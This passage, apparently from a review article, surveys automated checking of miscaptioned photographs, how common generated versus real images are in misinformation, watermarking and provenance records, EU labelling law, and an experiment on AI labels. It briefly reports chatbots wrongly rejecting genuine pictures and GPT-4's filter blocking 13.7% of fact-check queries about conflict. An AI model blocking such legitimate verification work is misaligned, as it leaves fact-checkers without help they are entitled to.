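A program can instead try to work out what a photograph shows before it judges any caption. Tonglet and colleagues built a test for this from 1,676 fact-checked pictures. Their program runs a reverse image search, keeps the three pages whose text best matches the picture, and asks a language model who took the picture, when, where and why. It uses the search results alone to decide whether the picture had been used before.

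Searching for a photograph's history raised one model's average score for dates from 13.5% with the picture alone to 39.4% with the retrieved pages. The model was Llava, and Tonglet and colleagues scored each date as 1/(1 + d), where d is the error in years, so an answer one year off gets 50%. The search found usable pages for only 66.2% of the pictures that fact-checkers had traced to earlier copies. Even with those pages, the best model gave the right year for only about a fifth of the pictures, and the scores for place were equivalent to an error of about a thousand kilometres.

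Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych (2025), in *COVE*, added a verdict on the caption and drew on more sources. Their program, COVE, works in six steps:

1. It searches the web with both the photograph and the caption, as Abdelnabi's program does. A few simple rules settle the clearest cases at this point, for example when the caption exactly matches one found with the photograph.
2. It uses CLIP to find people, landmarks and other subjects from Wikipedia that seem to appear in the photograph.
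3. A vision-language model describes the whole scene, the people and the separate objects.
4. A language model uses this material to predict the source, date, place, motive, people, things and event, answering "Unknown" where it can't tell.
5. If the date or place is missing, the program tries to work it out from the other answers and Wikipedia. For example, if it knows that a photograph shows the coronation of Jean-Bédel Bokassa, it can look up when that took place.
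6. A model compares the caption with the predicted context and decides whether it is accurate.

For the flood photograph, the fourth step should produce the town, the year 2019 and a river flood. The sixth step would then reject "on Tuesday", even though the caption describes the scene correctly. The same context would also help with the photograph's next false caption.

The researchers tested COVE on NewsCLIPpings and on 624 photographs from real fact-checks, each with one true and one false caption. The table compares it with SNIFFER and with AITR, a more complex program by Papadopoulos and colleagues that also searches the web. The last two columns give results for the fact-checked photographs. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

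| Program | Accuracy on NewsCLIPpings | Accuracy on fact-checked photographs | True captions accepted | False captions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITR | 93.5% | 52.6% | 81.4% | 23.9% |
| SNIFFER | 88.4% | 56.3% | 86.4% | 26.1% |
| COVE | 86.7% | 58.2% | 33.0% | 83.3% |
| COVE, given the true context | 95.1% | 95.9% | 99.7% | 92.1% |

AITR did best on NewsCLIPpings and worst on the fact-checked photographs. It rejected every pair for which the search had found captions, whether the pair's own caption was true or false. COVE had the highest accuracy of the three on the real cases, but it rejected two thirds of the true captions. If a newsroom checked 1,000 photographs, 50 of them with false captions, COVE would flag about 42 of the false captions and 640 of the true ones. SNIFFER would flag about 13 of the false captions and 130 of the true ones.

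The last row shows that comparing a caption with the right context is much easier than finding that context. This result is partly due to the test's design, because GPT-4 wrote the true captions from the same facts that the researchers then supplied. But the false captions came from fact-checks, and the program caught 92.1% of them.

COVE's score for dates fell from 41.5% on NewsCLIPpings to 7.0% on the fact-checked photographs. For these photographs, the researchers gave all the programs only the titles of the retrieved pages, without the text or publication date, to compare them fairly. A program that could read the pages in full would probably do better, since the publication date alone can disprove a caption.

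### Comparing the old caption with the new one

Once a search has found an older caption, a program must check whether it conflicts with the new one. *MultiCaption* provides 11,088 pairs of texts in 64 languages for testing this. Two texts contradict each other if they can't both be true of the same picture or video.

This test suits the flood case better than measuring how similar two captions are, because "in 2019" and "on Tuesday" can't both be true of one photograph. Without special training, the language model Mistral classified 64.4% of the English versions of the test pairs correctly and called too many pairs contradictory. Training raised its accuracy to 91.0%, and the trained model did equally well on the original-language texts.

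Some of that improvement may come from writing style. Every contradictory pair in the collection includes the title of a fact-check, while the other pairs consist of two claims. The researchers removed titles that openly denied the claim, but a trained model might still recognise how fact-checkers write. Finding a contradiction also doesn't show which text is false, so someone still has to know which caption gives the true context.

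### Agents that investigate a picture without a caption

The systems above follow a fixed order of steps. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent that chooses each step based on what it has found so far. The agent receives a picture without a caption and must decide whether the situation shown is real, regardless of how the picture was made. It can enlarge details, read signs, search with words or the picture, open pages and compare the picture with others. After at most 24 actions, it gives a verdict and cites its evidence.

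The researchers tested the agent on 1,527 pictures, 377 showing something true and 1,150 showing something false. The table gives results for three of the models they tried. The last column shows how often a model gave both the right verdict and sufficient evidence for it.

| Model | Balanced accuracy without search | Balanced accuracy as an agent | Right verdict with sufficient evidence, as an agent |
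|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the task as an agent | 65.7% | 79.1% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | 81.6% | 42.9% |

Without search, these models supplied sufficient evidence for a correct verdict in fewer than 10% of cases. Search therefore improved the reasons much more than the verdicts. Even so, about a third of the trained agent's correct verdicts lacked sufficient evidence. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which also helped with the training, rated whether the evidence was sufficient, so the exact figures depend partly on its ratings.

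The agent's balanced accuracy fell to 74.4% without word search and to 74.5% without image searches. The test is weak evidence about genuine photographs with false captions, because image generators made 1,238 of the 1,527 pictures. On the other 289, which came from the web, the trained agent scored 77.2%, compared with 74.5% for the original model without search.

The task also leaves out most miscaptioning. The agent would be right to judge the 2019 flood photograph real, because the street did flood. The false claim is in the caption, which the agent doesn't receive. It could catch the error only if the caption were part of the picture, as in a screenshot of the post.

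### When the history is missing or doesn't help

These systems depend on earlier copies of a photograph, which new photographs don't have. Testing a system without the captions found on the web gives a rough measure of the effect. On NewsCLIPpings pairs, COVE's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 77.9% without them, and its score for dates fell from 48.2% to 9.6%. It could still detect many mismatches from the photograph and Wikipedia, but it could rarely determine when the picture was taken.

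A copy may also exist where the program can't reach it. Search engines don't index private messages, and *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* reports that 82% of English-speaking online news users in India use WhatsApp. A photograph can circulate there for days without leaving a public copy. Programs that collect web pages usually can't read social media posts either, although a fact-checker can open them in a browser.

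Language and region also affect what a search finds. Abdelnabi and colleagues discarded every page whose title was not in English. COVE kept pages in languages such as Amharic, Hindi and Telugu, but it often matched African and South Asian photographs with the wrong Wikipedia subjects. These mismatches caused a third of its errors in a sample of the fact-checked photographs and none in a sample from NewsCLIPpings. Mistral compared captions equally well in their original languages, so the main difficulty may be finding the right material.

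Test scores can be too high when the search returns a fact-check of the picture being tested, because the program can copy the verdict. Copying the verdict is useful to a reader, but it doesn't show how the program would handle a false caption that nobody has checked yet. Tonglet and colleagues excluded fact-checks by other organisations and anything published after the fact-check that supplied the picture, but at least one fact-check still got through. Wang and colleagues blocked their agent from fact-checking websites.

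Even a complete history of a photograph may not show whether the story is true. A photograph of a 2020 parade supporting Donald Trump in Amish Ohio came with the claim that over 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for him in Pennsylvania in 2024. The history proves that the photograph is old, but it can't show how many people registered. Similarly, if the dam story correctly labels its photograph as being from 2019, the photograph's history can't show whether the dam failed. A fact-checker then has to look for reports of the failure itself.

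Searching for a photograph's history takes more work than running an image detector. COVE calls large models several times for each photograph, and Tonglet and colleagues say this takes a lot of computation. The EviScene agent might need up to 24 million actions to check a million pictures. A platform could reduce the work by checking only pictures that are spreading quickly, but false captions would then reach many people before the checks began.

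### Chatbots as verifiers

A reader can also ask a general chatbot whether a photograph matches its caption. Without a search, the model may reject a genuine picture because the scene isn't typical of what the caption describes. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, a real photograph of passengers stranded outside the railway station in Guangzhou, China. The model rejected the caption because the crowd looked too orderly and no trains or platforms were visible. SNIFFER accepted the caption, citing pages about passengers stranded there by snow. On a sample of 400 pairs, GPT-4V wrongly rejected 26% of the genuine ones.

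Newer models can make similar mistakes, and searching doesn't always correct them. In the EviScene test, without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly rejected 71% of the pictures that showed something true. When it worked as an agent, it wrongly rejected 70%. For GPT-5.5, the rate was 20% without search and 16% as an agent. Most of these pictures were generated illustrations of real situations, so the error rates for news photographs may differ.

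A chatbot may also refuse to answer. Tonglet and colleagues examined GPT-4's answers about 100 fact-checked pictures and found that its content filter had blocked 13.7% of them, mostly those about conflicts and violence.

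## How much misleading news uses generated pictures, and how much uses real ones?

Misleading posts still use real pictures more often than generated ones. In a collection of about 66,000 notes on image posts on X up to January 2026, 60.2% concerned miscaptioned pictures, 23.3% edited ones and 16.3% AI-generated ones. The generated share is growing, and European fact-checkers now devote about a tenth to a fifth of their articles to content made or altered with AI. Nobody has counted how often the accompanying text was machine-written.

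### Fact-checks up to 2023

*AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) analysed 135,838 English-language fact-checks from sites such as Snopes, PolitiFact and AFP. A team of 83 trained raters in India and the United States recorded how each false claim used pictures, video or sound. The raters accepted the fact-checkers' findings as correct.

About 80% of recent claims were "media-based", meaning that without the picture or recording they would make no sense, lose their evidence or be much less persuasive. Video became more common than images in 2022, and by late 2023 more than 60% of media-based claims involved video.

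The raters distinguished three ways an image can mislead. It can be altered or generated, it can come with a false account of what it shows, or it can merely display a false written claim, such as a slogan on a plain background. False accounts of what a picture shows were the most common kind in every period with enough data, and altered or generated pictures were the least common. Dufour and colleagues point out that this order matches the effort involved, since a false caption requires no work on the image.

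In most of the pictures with a false context, the misleading words were written on the picture itself. People can share such a picture without copying a caption. A program that compares pictures with captions must first read those words and separate them from the photograph.

AI images were a tiny share of altered or generated pictures until early 2023. They then increased abruptly, around the time a generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral. By the end of the study, they were nearly as common as conventional edits to a scene or to the text on an object. Altered and generated pictures together still remained less common than pictures presented in a false context.

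Some of this increase may reflect fact-checkers' interest in AI images. In early 2023 the average number of fact-checks per AI image rose sharply, then fell back to about the level for conventional edits. Dufour and colleagues counted each picture only once, so repeated checks of the pope picture did not inflate the AI share, but fact-checkers may also have chosen more AI images to check. The AI share could also be too low, because the raters recorded a picture as AI-made only if the fact-check said so, and some pictures that looked generated had fact-checks that didn't mention it.

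The data end in November 2023, and Tonglet and colleagues' collection of fact-checked pictures ends a month later, so neither can show what happened after image generators became part of widely used chatbots.

### Posts on X up to January 2026

Chrysidis and colleagues built CONVEX, a collection covering five years of X's Community Notes. X displays a note only after raters who usually disagree with one another have found it helpful. The researchers kept notes whose writers called a post misleading and mentioned an image or a video. This gave them 66,135 note-and-post pairs for images and 86,131 for videos.

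| | Miscaptioned | Edited | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of image pairs | 60.2% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Share of video pairs | 75.6% | 9.3% | 12.8% |
| Representation among viral image posts (1 = proportional) | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.56 |
| Median time until an image post's first note | 9.4 hours | 8.5 hours | 11.7 hours |
| Image posts on which raters reached agreement | 28.4% | 30.4% | 30.5% |

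A post with several notes can be counted more than once in the first two rows. This has little effect on the shares, because the average number of notes per image post was similar for all three kinds, from 1.78 for AI-generated pictures to 1.89 for miscaptioned ones. Counting each post once would raise the AI-generated share of images only to about 17%.

The 16.3% is also an average over a period in which the number of AI-generated images in the collection rose from 1,524 in 2023 to 3,822 in 2024 and 5,520 in 2025. The number increased around the release of popular generators, while the number of edited images stayed fairly stable. The AI-generated share was therefore probably above 16.3% by late 2025, although miscaptioned images were still the largest group.

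A simple count gives a post that ten people saw the same weight as one that millions saw. Chrysidis and colleagues therefore looked at the 1% of posts each month with the most reposts, likes and replies. They divided each category's share of these viral posts by its share of all posts. The ratio for AI-generated images was 1.56, meaning their share of viral posts was 56% higher than their share of all posts. At that rate, they would make up about a quarter of viral image posts, and miscaptioned images a little over half. These figures are rough because the ratios are averages over months with few viral posts.

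Posts with AI-generated pictures received relatively more likes, while posts with miscaptioned pictures received relatively more reposts and replies. Chrysidis and colleagues interpret the likes as passive approval and the reposts and replies as argument.

Raters reached agreement slightly more often about AI-generated images than about miscaptioned ones, and the gap was wider for videos (36.2% for AI-generated, 29.5% for miscaptioned). One possible reason is that a contributor can point to a visible fault in a generated image or to a detection tool's result, but may need a longer explanation to show that a photograph is old or from another place.

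In each category, raters did not agree on about 70% of the image posts. Many posts in the collection are therefore "misleading" only in the opinion of the person who wrote the note. A note's reason can also be wrong. Contributors increasingly cite chatbots as evidence that a picture is AI-generated, often by linking to an answer from Grok, X's own chatbot. The researchers based their labels partly on the notes, so a chatbot's mistake could end up in the count.

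### Newer counts by fact-checkers

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) asks members of its fact-checking network each month how many articles they published and how many dealt with content made or altered with AI. In October 2025, 210 of 1,722 articles (12%) dealt with such content, a record at the time (EDMO, 2025). The share rose to 14% in November (EDMO, 2025) and about 16% in December (EDMO, 2026).

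EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) puts the share at 20% (338 of 1,690 articles) in March 2026, matching January's record. The share then fell to about 11% in May and recovered to 15% (210 of 1,361) in June, according to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). EDMO attributes the June increase mainly to a fashion for AI-generated videos of football fans. The share depends on what is in the news, so a single month is a poor guide to the trend.

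National fact-checkers report similar growth. In India, AI-generated content accounted for 20.5% of BOOM's 1,067 fact-checks in 2025, up from 8.35% in 2024 (Chowdhury, *BOOM Annual Report 2025*, 2026). In Britain, Full Fact's staff suspected AI in four fact-checks in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, though Full Fact doesn't present this as a rigorous count (*Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025*, 2025).

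These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 16.3% for images on X because EDMO's figures include video and sound, and combine wholly generated content with AI edits. Many of the remaining articles concern invented quotations or statistics rather than real photographs. For example, a false report in June claimed that the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić had refused to wear a rainbow armband.

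Old photographs and generated pictures often support the same false stories. During the war with Iran, AI-made images showed an Israeli battalion surrendering to Hezbollah, while old, unrelated photographs supposedly showed destruction in Tel Aviv, Dubai and Riyadh. Some people also claimed that genuine footage of Benjamin Netanyahu was AI-generated, to support the rumour that he was dead.

### Slanted and decorative pictures

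A picture can accompany a false claim without being generated, edited or miscaptioned. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues developed a finer classification of 25 ways a picture and text can mislead together in *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation* (2026). They used the vision-language model Qwen3.5 to apply it to 26,979 image posts with Community Notes, in at least seven languages.

The most common category, with more than 7,000 posts, was "slanted", meaning that the post identifies the picture correctly but draws a false or exaggerated conclusion from it. One post claimed that Apple and Google had banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on all their devices, above a screenshot of a headline that mentioned only Italy and some other countries. The category also includes pseudoscientific charts and maps, such as earthquake predictions, which were especially common in Japanese posts.

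The next most common categories were "decorative" and "mismatch". "Mismatch" is close to what is usually called miscaptioning. For example, a post about Pakistan shooting down an Indian Rafale jet used a photograph of a different aircraft that had crashed in Rajasthan in September 2024. Mismatches were especially common in posts about armed conflict. Fake images, which include forged documents and staged scenes as well as AI-generated pictures, were about as common as edited ones.

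A decorative picture plays no part in the deception. The model had to label a picture decorative if removing or replacing it would not change the post's message and the post did not describe it misleadingly. In the researchers' example, a post with an unedited official portrait of a politician falsely announces the politician's arrest for fraud.

An image detector would correctly classify the portrait as a real photograph. A program that looks for mismatches between picture and text would correctly find that the portrait shows the person named in the post. A search for earlier copies would lead to the politician's official website, which confirms who it is but has no information about an arrest. The false claim would pass all three checks even if they worked perfectly, so to catch it, someone has to find out whether the arrest happened.

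The same is true of the version of the dam story that uses the correctly dated 2019 photograph only as background. If a forger generated a decorative picture instead, an image detector might flag it, but removing the picture would leave the false story intact. Decorative pictures can still matter because a picture beside a claim can change how accurate people think the claim is, as Dufour and colleagues note.

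Real photographs with slanted descriptions cause similar difficulties. If a post describes a photograph of a few hundred protesters as a march of thousands, the place, date and event may all be correct. A model might detect that the crowd looks too small, but a close-up would provide little evidence of the crowd's size.

The three studies got different results partly because they selected their material differently. Chrysidis and colleagues kept only notes that mentioned an image or video. A note on the false arrest would probably discuss the arrest, not the portrait, so their search would tend to miss decorative pictures. Borenstein and colleagues kept posts with an image regardless of what the note discussed. They also applied their scheme to 3,629 examples from Dufour and colleagues' collection, choosing only cases where the picture played an active part. In that sample, mismatches were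 by far the most common category and decorative pictures were much rarer, as one would expect from that selection.

The order of the categories is also less certain than the number of posts suggests. When the researchers checked a sample of the model's labels, they judged 79.3% to be correct, but it is easier to accept a reasonable label than to choose the same one independently. When two researchers separately labelled about 90 posts, they chose the same main category 65.2% of the time, and the model matched a human choice 49.1% of the time. Whether a picture is slanted or mismatched is often a matter of judgement.

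### What a detector would do with 1,000 misleading posts

Suppose a platform runs an image detector on 1,000 misleading image posts, in the same proportions as the images in CONVEX. About 602 would have miscaptioned pictures, 233 edited ones and 163 generated ones, with two left unclassified. The table shows the results for the detector B-Free, using the rates Chrysidis and colleagues measured on X, 52.7% for generated pictures and 27.8% for miscaptioned photographs.

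| Kind of picture | Posts | Flagged by B-Free | Flagged by a perfect detector of generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 602 | 167 | 0 |
| Edited | 233 | not measured | 0 |
| AI-generated | 163 | 86 | 163 |
| Unclassified | 2 | not measured | 0 |

At its late-2025 detection rate of 41.7%, B-Free would flag about 68 of the 163 generated pictures. It would also flag nearly twice as many real photographs, not counting edited pictures.

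The 167 flagged photographs do come from misleading posts, so a moderator who investigated them would find a problem, though not the one flagged. If the platform automatically labelled the pictures "AI-generated", it would spread a new false claim about genuine photographs, much like the one about the Netanyahu footage.

A perfect detector of generated pictures would avoid those errors but still leave 837 of the 1,000 posts unflagged. If it also caught every edited picture, about 604 would remain. Checking only viral posts would help somewhat, since roughly 250 in 1,000 of those would have generated pictures, but about 750 would still go unflagged. Even if the share of generated pictures among all posts doubled to 326 in 1,000, a perfect detector of them would miss about two thirds of the posts.

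These numbers come from posts that someone already singled out as misleading. On a platform's whole stream of pictures, most of which are probably harmless, false alarms would outnumber correct flags by much more. The proportions could also differ on other platforms, in private messages and on news sites. The collections may also lack the worst cases, because platforms delete posts. Chrysidis and colleagues could not include deleted posts, and Dufour and colleagues expect the more harmful claims to disappear from their sources sooner.

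### The missing count of machine-written text

None of these studies recorded whether a person or a language model wrote the text beside the picture. They therefore can't show how often genuine photographs appear with machine-written false articles, the combination from 2020.

Running a text detector over the existing collections would probably not show how much misleading news uses machine-written text. The posts that Borenstein and colleagues collected average 19.4 words, which is too short for most detectors. In many other cases the claim is written on the picture, so a program would first have to extract it. A short human-written post may also link to a long machine-written article, which the count would miss.

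Estimates of how much text on the web and in newspapers is machine-written can't provide the missing data, because they cover both accurate and false articles. For a useful count, researchers would start with full articles that fact-checkers had found false, then record separately where the text and the picture came from.

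## What do watermarks, provenance records and AI labels add?

A watermark or signed provenance record is better evidence of a picture's origin than an image detector's score, as long as it survives. Neither shows whether the caption is true, so a photograph can carry a valid camera record and still appear beside a false claim. Labels that tell readers only where a picture came from can backfire. In an experiment with 1,354 people, "AI-Generated" labels made false claims with generated pictures slightly less convincing but made false claims with human-made pictures more convincing.

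### How an invisible watermark works

A watermark is a signal that the company behind an image generator adds to its images. A program designed to detect that signal can check for it directly, while image detectors rely on traces that the generator leaves by accident.

A simple watermark shows how a signal too faint to see can still be easy to detect. Suppose a company has a secret list that assigns +1 or −1 at random to every pixel position. It adds each value to the brightness of the matching pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. To check a picture, the company multiplies each pixel's brightness by its value in the list and averages the results. The positive and negative products nearly cancel in an unmarked picture, so the average is close to 0. The watermark adds 1 to every product, which brings the average close to 1. With a million pixels, chance typically moves the average by only about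 0.1.

This version fails if someone trims the left edge of the picture, because the pixels no longer line up with the list. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, instead uses two neural networks, which Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe in *SynthID-Image*. An encoder adds the watermark to a finished picture, and a decoder later looks for it. The encoder can work on pictures from any generator, and the decoder needs neither the original picture nor the prompt. The watermark can also hold a short message. A stronger signal survives more damage but is easier to see, and a longer message is harder to recover.

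Gowal and colleagues compared watermarking systems with each decoder set to flag only 0.1% of unmarked pictures. At that rate, a newsroom that checked 900 genuine photographs would expect about one false alarm. GPT-5-mini, the most accurate program in the test on X, would have wrongly flagged about 135 of them.

A watermark shows only that an AI tool processed the picture. According to OpenAI, which also uses SynthID, the signal doesn't show whether its software generated the picture or only edited an existing one, as with Ro Khanna's photograph. Someone could therefore try to discredit a genuine photograph by asking an AI tool for a tiny edit and then pointing to the watermark.

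### How a signed record works

A provenance record is information attached to a file. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Google and OpenAI. The record can list which tool made the file, when, and what edits followed. The software also calculates a hash, a short code derived from the picture, and signs the record with a secret key. Other programs can verify the signature without that key. If someone alters the picture or attaches the record to a different one, the hash no longer matches.

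Google's Pixel 10 phones sign every JPEG photograph from their built-in camera app. Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the phone creates and stores its keys in a security chip. Google certifies a key only after checking that the request comes from a genuine phone and app. Each key signs a single photograph, so nobody can use the keys to link one person's pictures. A protected clock lets the phone sign the time even when offline. Google says that Google Photos labels an ordinary Pixel 10 photograph "Media captured with a camera".

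Those words are true of a miscaptioned photograph too. If the camera that took the 2019 flood photograph had signed it, the record would still be valid when the picture appeared with the dam story. A careful reader could notice that the signed date contradicts the caption "Main Street under water on Tuesday". But a forger could remove the record by taking a screenshot, and few readers would find a missing record suspicious while most photographs have none.

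Even a complete provenance record would often not help. Dave Fanning's photograph could have had a valid signature and still appeared above a headline about another broadcaster's trial.

A valid camera record also doesn't prove that the photographed scene was real. If someone photographed a generated picture on a screen, the new file would probably receive a valid camera record, and the picture's watermark might not survive. A survey of checking tools by the EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, describes a case in which Google's tool failed to detect a Google-generated image photographed from a screen.

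### A watermark in a fact-check

On 30 November 2026, an X user posted a picture that appeared to show an American airport security agent in a face-covering veil scanning a passenger. Two days later, Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows TSA Agent In Face-Covering Veil Scanning Passenger At Airport* (2026) identified it as AI-generated. OpenAI's checking tool had found a SynthID watermark, and the commercial detector Hive had rated the picture 99.2% likely to be AI-generated.

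The fact-checkers also studied the scene. A sign read "Welcome to United States of America", without "the", and the patch on the agent's shoulder was illegible. The sign suggested a port of entry, where customs officers, not security agents, would normally process arrivals. These details supported the verdict, although a real sign can contain a mistake. The watermark was stronger evidence because a picture that had never passed through OpenAI's software would be very unlikely to contain it.

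The fact-check of Netanyahu's supposed whiteboard in October also traced the picture to OpenAI's generators. In both cases, whoever posted the picture had left the watermark intact. If the tool finds no watermark, the result is inconclusive.

### Which pictures carry marks, and how they lose them

Google's SynthID watermark is now widespread. Google had applied it to more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). In November 2025, Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* put the total at 20 billion pieces of content. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* lists Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs as other companies that have adopted it or are adopting it.

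The table summarises what Google and OpenAI say on their own pages and what the EBU found about Meta and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

| Source | What carries a mark | Kind of mark | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI tools | Images, video and audio | SynthID | Anyone, for example in the Gemini app |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT and programming interface | Images | SynthID and a C2PA record | Anyone, on OpenAI's website |
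| OpenAI's ChatGPT in the EU | Text | textGrain, a text watermark | Approved researchers and institutions |
| Meta's AI tools | Images and other media | Content Seal, Meta's own watermark | Anyone, in a preview version |
| ByteDance's AI tools | Images and video | Invisible watermarks and C2PA records | Anyone, in a preview version |
| Pixel 10 camera app | Photographs | C2PA record | Anyone who opens the file in Google Photos |

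Most detection tools recognise only one company's watermark, so a fact-checker may have to try several. A tool can also miss that company's older pictures. OpenAI, for example, began adding SynthID to images in May 2026, and its coverage currently excludes some older models that it plans to retire. Someone may also be able to avoid marks altogether by using a generator that doesn't add them.

Provenance records are easier to lose than watermarks. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, screenshots, resizing and changes of file format among the causes of this loss. OpenAI combines the two because a watermark may survive a screenshot, while a record can hold more information.

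Heavy cropping or compression can also make a SynthID watermark undetectable, and people have published tools that they say remove it. The EBU cites a Reuters test in July in which Meta's checker missed some cropped images that Meta's own AI had generated.

### Watermarks in text

A text watermark might identify an article such as the dam story as machine-written. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would watermark ChatGPT's text in the EU.

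Its method, textGrain, changes how the model chooses among possible words. Suppose "flooded" and "swamped" are equally likely to come next. One set of probabilities might make them 80% and 20%, and another 20% and 80%, so that each word still averages 50%. A secret key determines which set applies, and the model then picks a word at random using those probabilities. Someone with the key can count how often the text contains the favoured word. The expected share is 80% in watermarked text and 50% in other text.

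Over 100 such choices, 80 favoured words would be unmistakably more than the 50 expected without a watermark. Captions and short posts are hard to check because they offer few choices. Over five choices, a text without a watermark would contain at least four favoured words almost one time in five. The model also has fewer choices when the wording must be exact, and paraphrasing or translating the text can remove the signal.

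OpenAI tested the watermark on answers to 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. Ordinary text detectors have far higher detection rates on news articles, although they were tested on different texts. The company can strengthen the signal for languages where detection is weak. The watermark doesn't depend on a model's usual style, so it might still help when a forger asks the model to imitate a particular newspaper.

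### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the images, audio, video and text those systems produce. People and organisations that use the systems must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper may not have to label a machine-written article that its editors have checked.

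The EBU's survey describes the law as requiring labels on all AI-generated or modified content. That appears too broad, because the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* separates the general duty to mark content from the narrower duty to label it.

The rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output. The duty therefore now covers older systems too. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave providers the extra time. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law was published on 24 July. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, says the change cut the grace period from six months to three, although 2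 August and 2 December are four months apart.

A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code includes an optional EU icon for labels. According to OpenAI, which has signed it, the code doesn't require watermarks in texts of fewer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Most captions and social media posts are shorter than that.

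China also has labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that they apply to platforms where people share content as well as to AI providers.

The EU's marking and labelling duties don't apply to a real photograph with a false, human-written caption, because no part of it comes from AI. They would cover the dam article if a language model wrote it, but a forger has little reason to add the label.

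### What labels did to readers' beliefs

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested labels in April 2025 with participants from the United States and the EU. Each participant saw 24 simulated social media posts, 12 with generated pictures and 12 with human-made ones. Six posts in each group made true claims and six made false ones. After each post, participants answered a yes-or-no question about its main claim, such as "Did a migrant mob storm a hospital in Birmingham, England?", and rated their confidence.

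The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw no labels, and another saw "AI-Generated" on every generated picture. In the last group, a third of the pictures were mislabeled, so some human-made pictures had the label and some generated ones did not.

Before the survey, the researchers set out three possible effects of labels. Labels might make people think harder about every post and so judge all of them better. They might make people think harder only about labelled posts. Or people might simply treat a label as a sign that a claim was false and no label as a sign that it was true.

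The results mostly matched the last possibility. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that did not. The changes in odds follow from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

| Picture and claim | Change in the odds of a correct answer | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|
| Generated picture, false claim | About 24% higher | z = 3.47, p < 0.001 |
| Generated picture, true claim | About 20% lower | z = −4.22, p < 0.001 |
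| Human-made picture, false claim | About 14% lower | z = −3.15, p = 0.002 |
| Human-made picture, true claim | No clear change | z = 0.33, p = 0.74 |

The benefit was small. Participants correctly rejected false claims with generated pictures 84.9% of the time when the pictures were labeled and 82.1% of the time when they were not. The harms were of similar size. If people would otherwise judge a claim correctly half the time, a 20% drop in the odds lowers that to about 44%, and a 14% drop to about 46%.

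The researchers also measured how well participants distinguished true claims from false ones, whatever their general tendency to believe or doubt:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Here H is the share of true claims a participant believed, FA is the share of false claims they believed, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them (p = 0.046). For a person with no leaning towards belief or doubt, these scores correspond to judging about 59% of claims correctly without labels and 58% with them. Labels therefore gave no overall improvement and may have made judgement slightly worse.

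Wrong labels influenced people too. The group that saw wrong labels was worse at rejecting false claims with generated pictures and better at accepting true ones than the correctly labelled group, as one would expect if people followed the labels. Many participants distrusted the labels, often without reason. In the correctly labelled group, 67.3% thought they had noticed generated pictures without a label, although there were none. Still, 75.7% of those who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

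Participants may have assumed that the platform labelled every false post, so a post without a label must be true. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. Or the labels may have drawn attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The experiment also differed from ordinary social media in that it used equal numbers of true and false claims, rewrote some captions, and recruited participants from a paid survey panel. An earlier study by Altay and Gilardi found no such side effect on unlabelled headlines, so the effect may be specific to pictures. Among misleading posts on X, miscaptioned pictures outnumber generated ones by nearly four to one, so if the effect occurs on a platform like that, a small increase in belief in miscaptioned posts could outweigh the benefit of labelling.

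Lynch and Hanna say Google signs every Pixel 10 photograph because of the implied truth effect. They want people to distinguish media with proof of how it was made from media without it, instead of sorting it into "AI" and "not AI". This avoids suggesting that every unmarked picture is real. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study of similar records in which participants confused the credibility of the record with that of the media. A reader who sees "Media captured with a camera" under the flood photograph might likewise trust the dam story more.

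### Why a photograph makes a claim more believable

Even a photograph that offers no evidence for a claim can make people more likely to believe it. Eryn Newman and colleagues reported this in 2012 in *Nonprobative Photographs (or Words) Inflate Truthiness*, and later research has linked pictures to attention and belief. One proposed explanation is the "realism heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people trust content that looks like a direct record of the world.

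*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* cites a 2020 study by Michael Hameleers and colleagues in which people rated false claims with pictures as more credible than the same claims in text alone. Written rebuttals made both less credible, but people still found the claims with pictures more credible. The NeuralNews reader tests can't isolate the effect of pictures on the credibility of machine-written articles.

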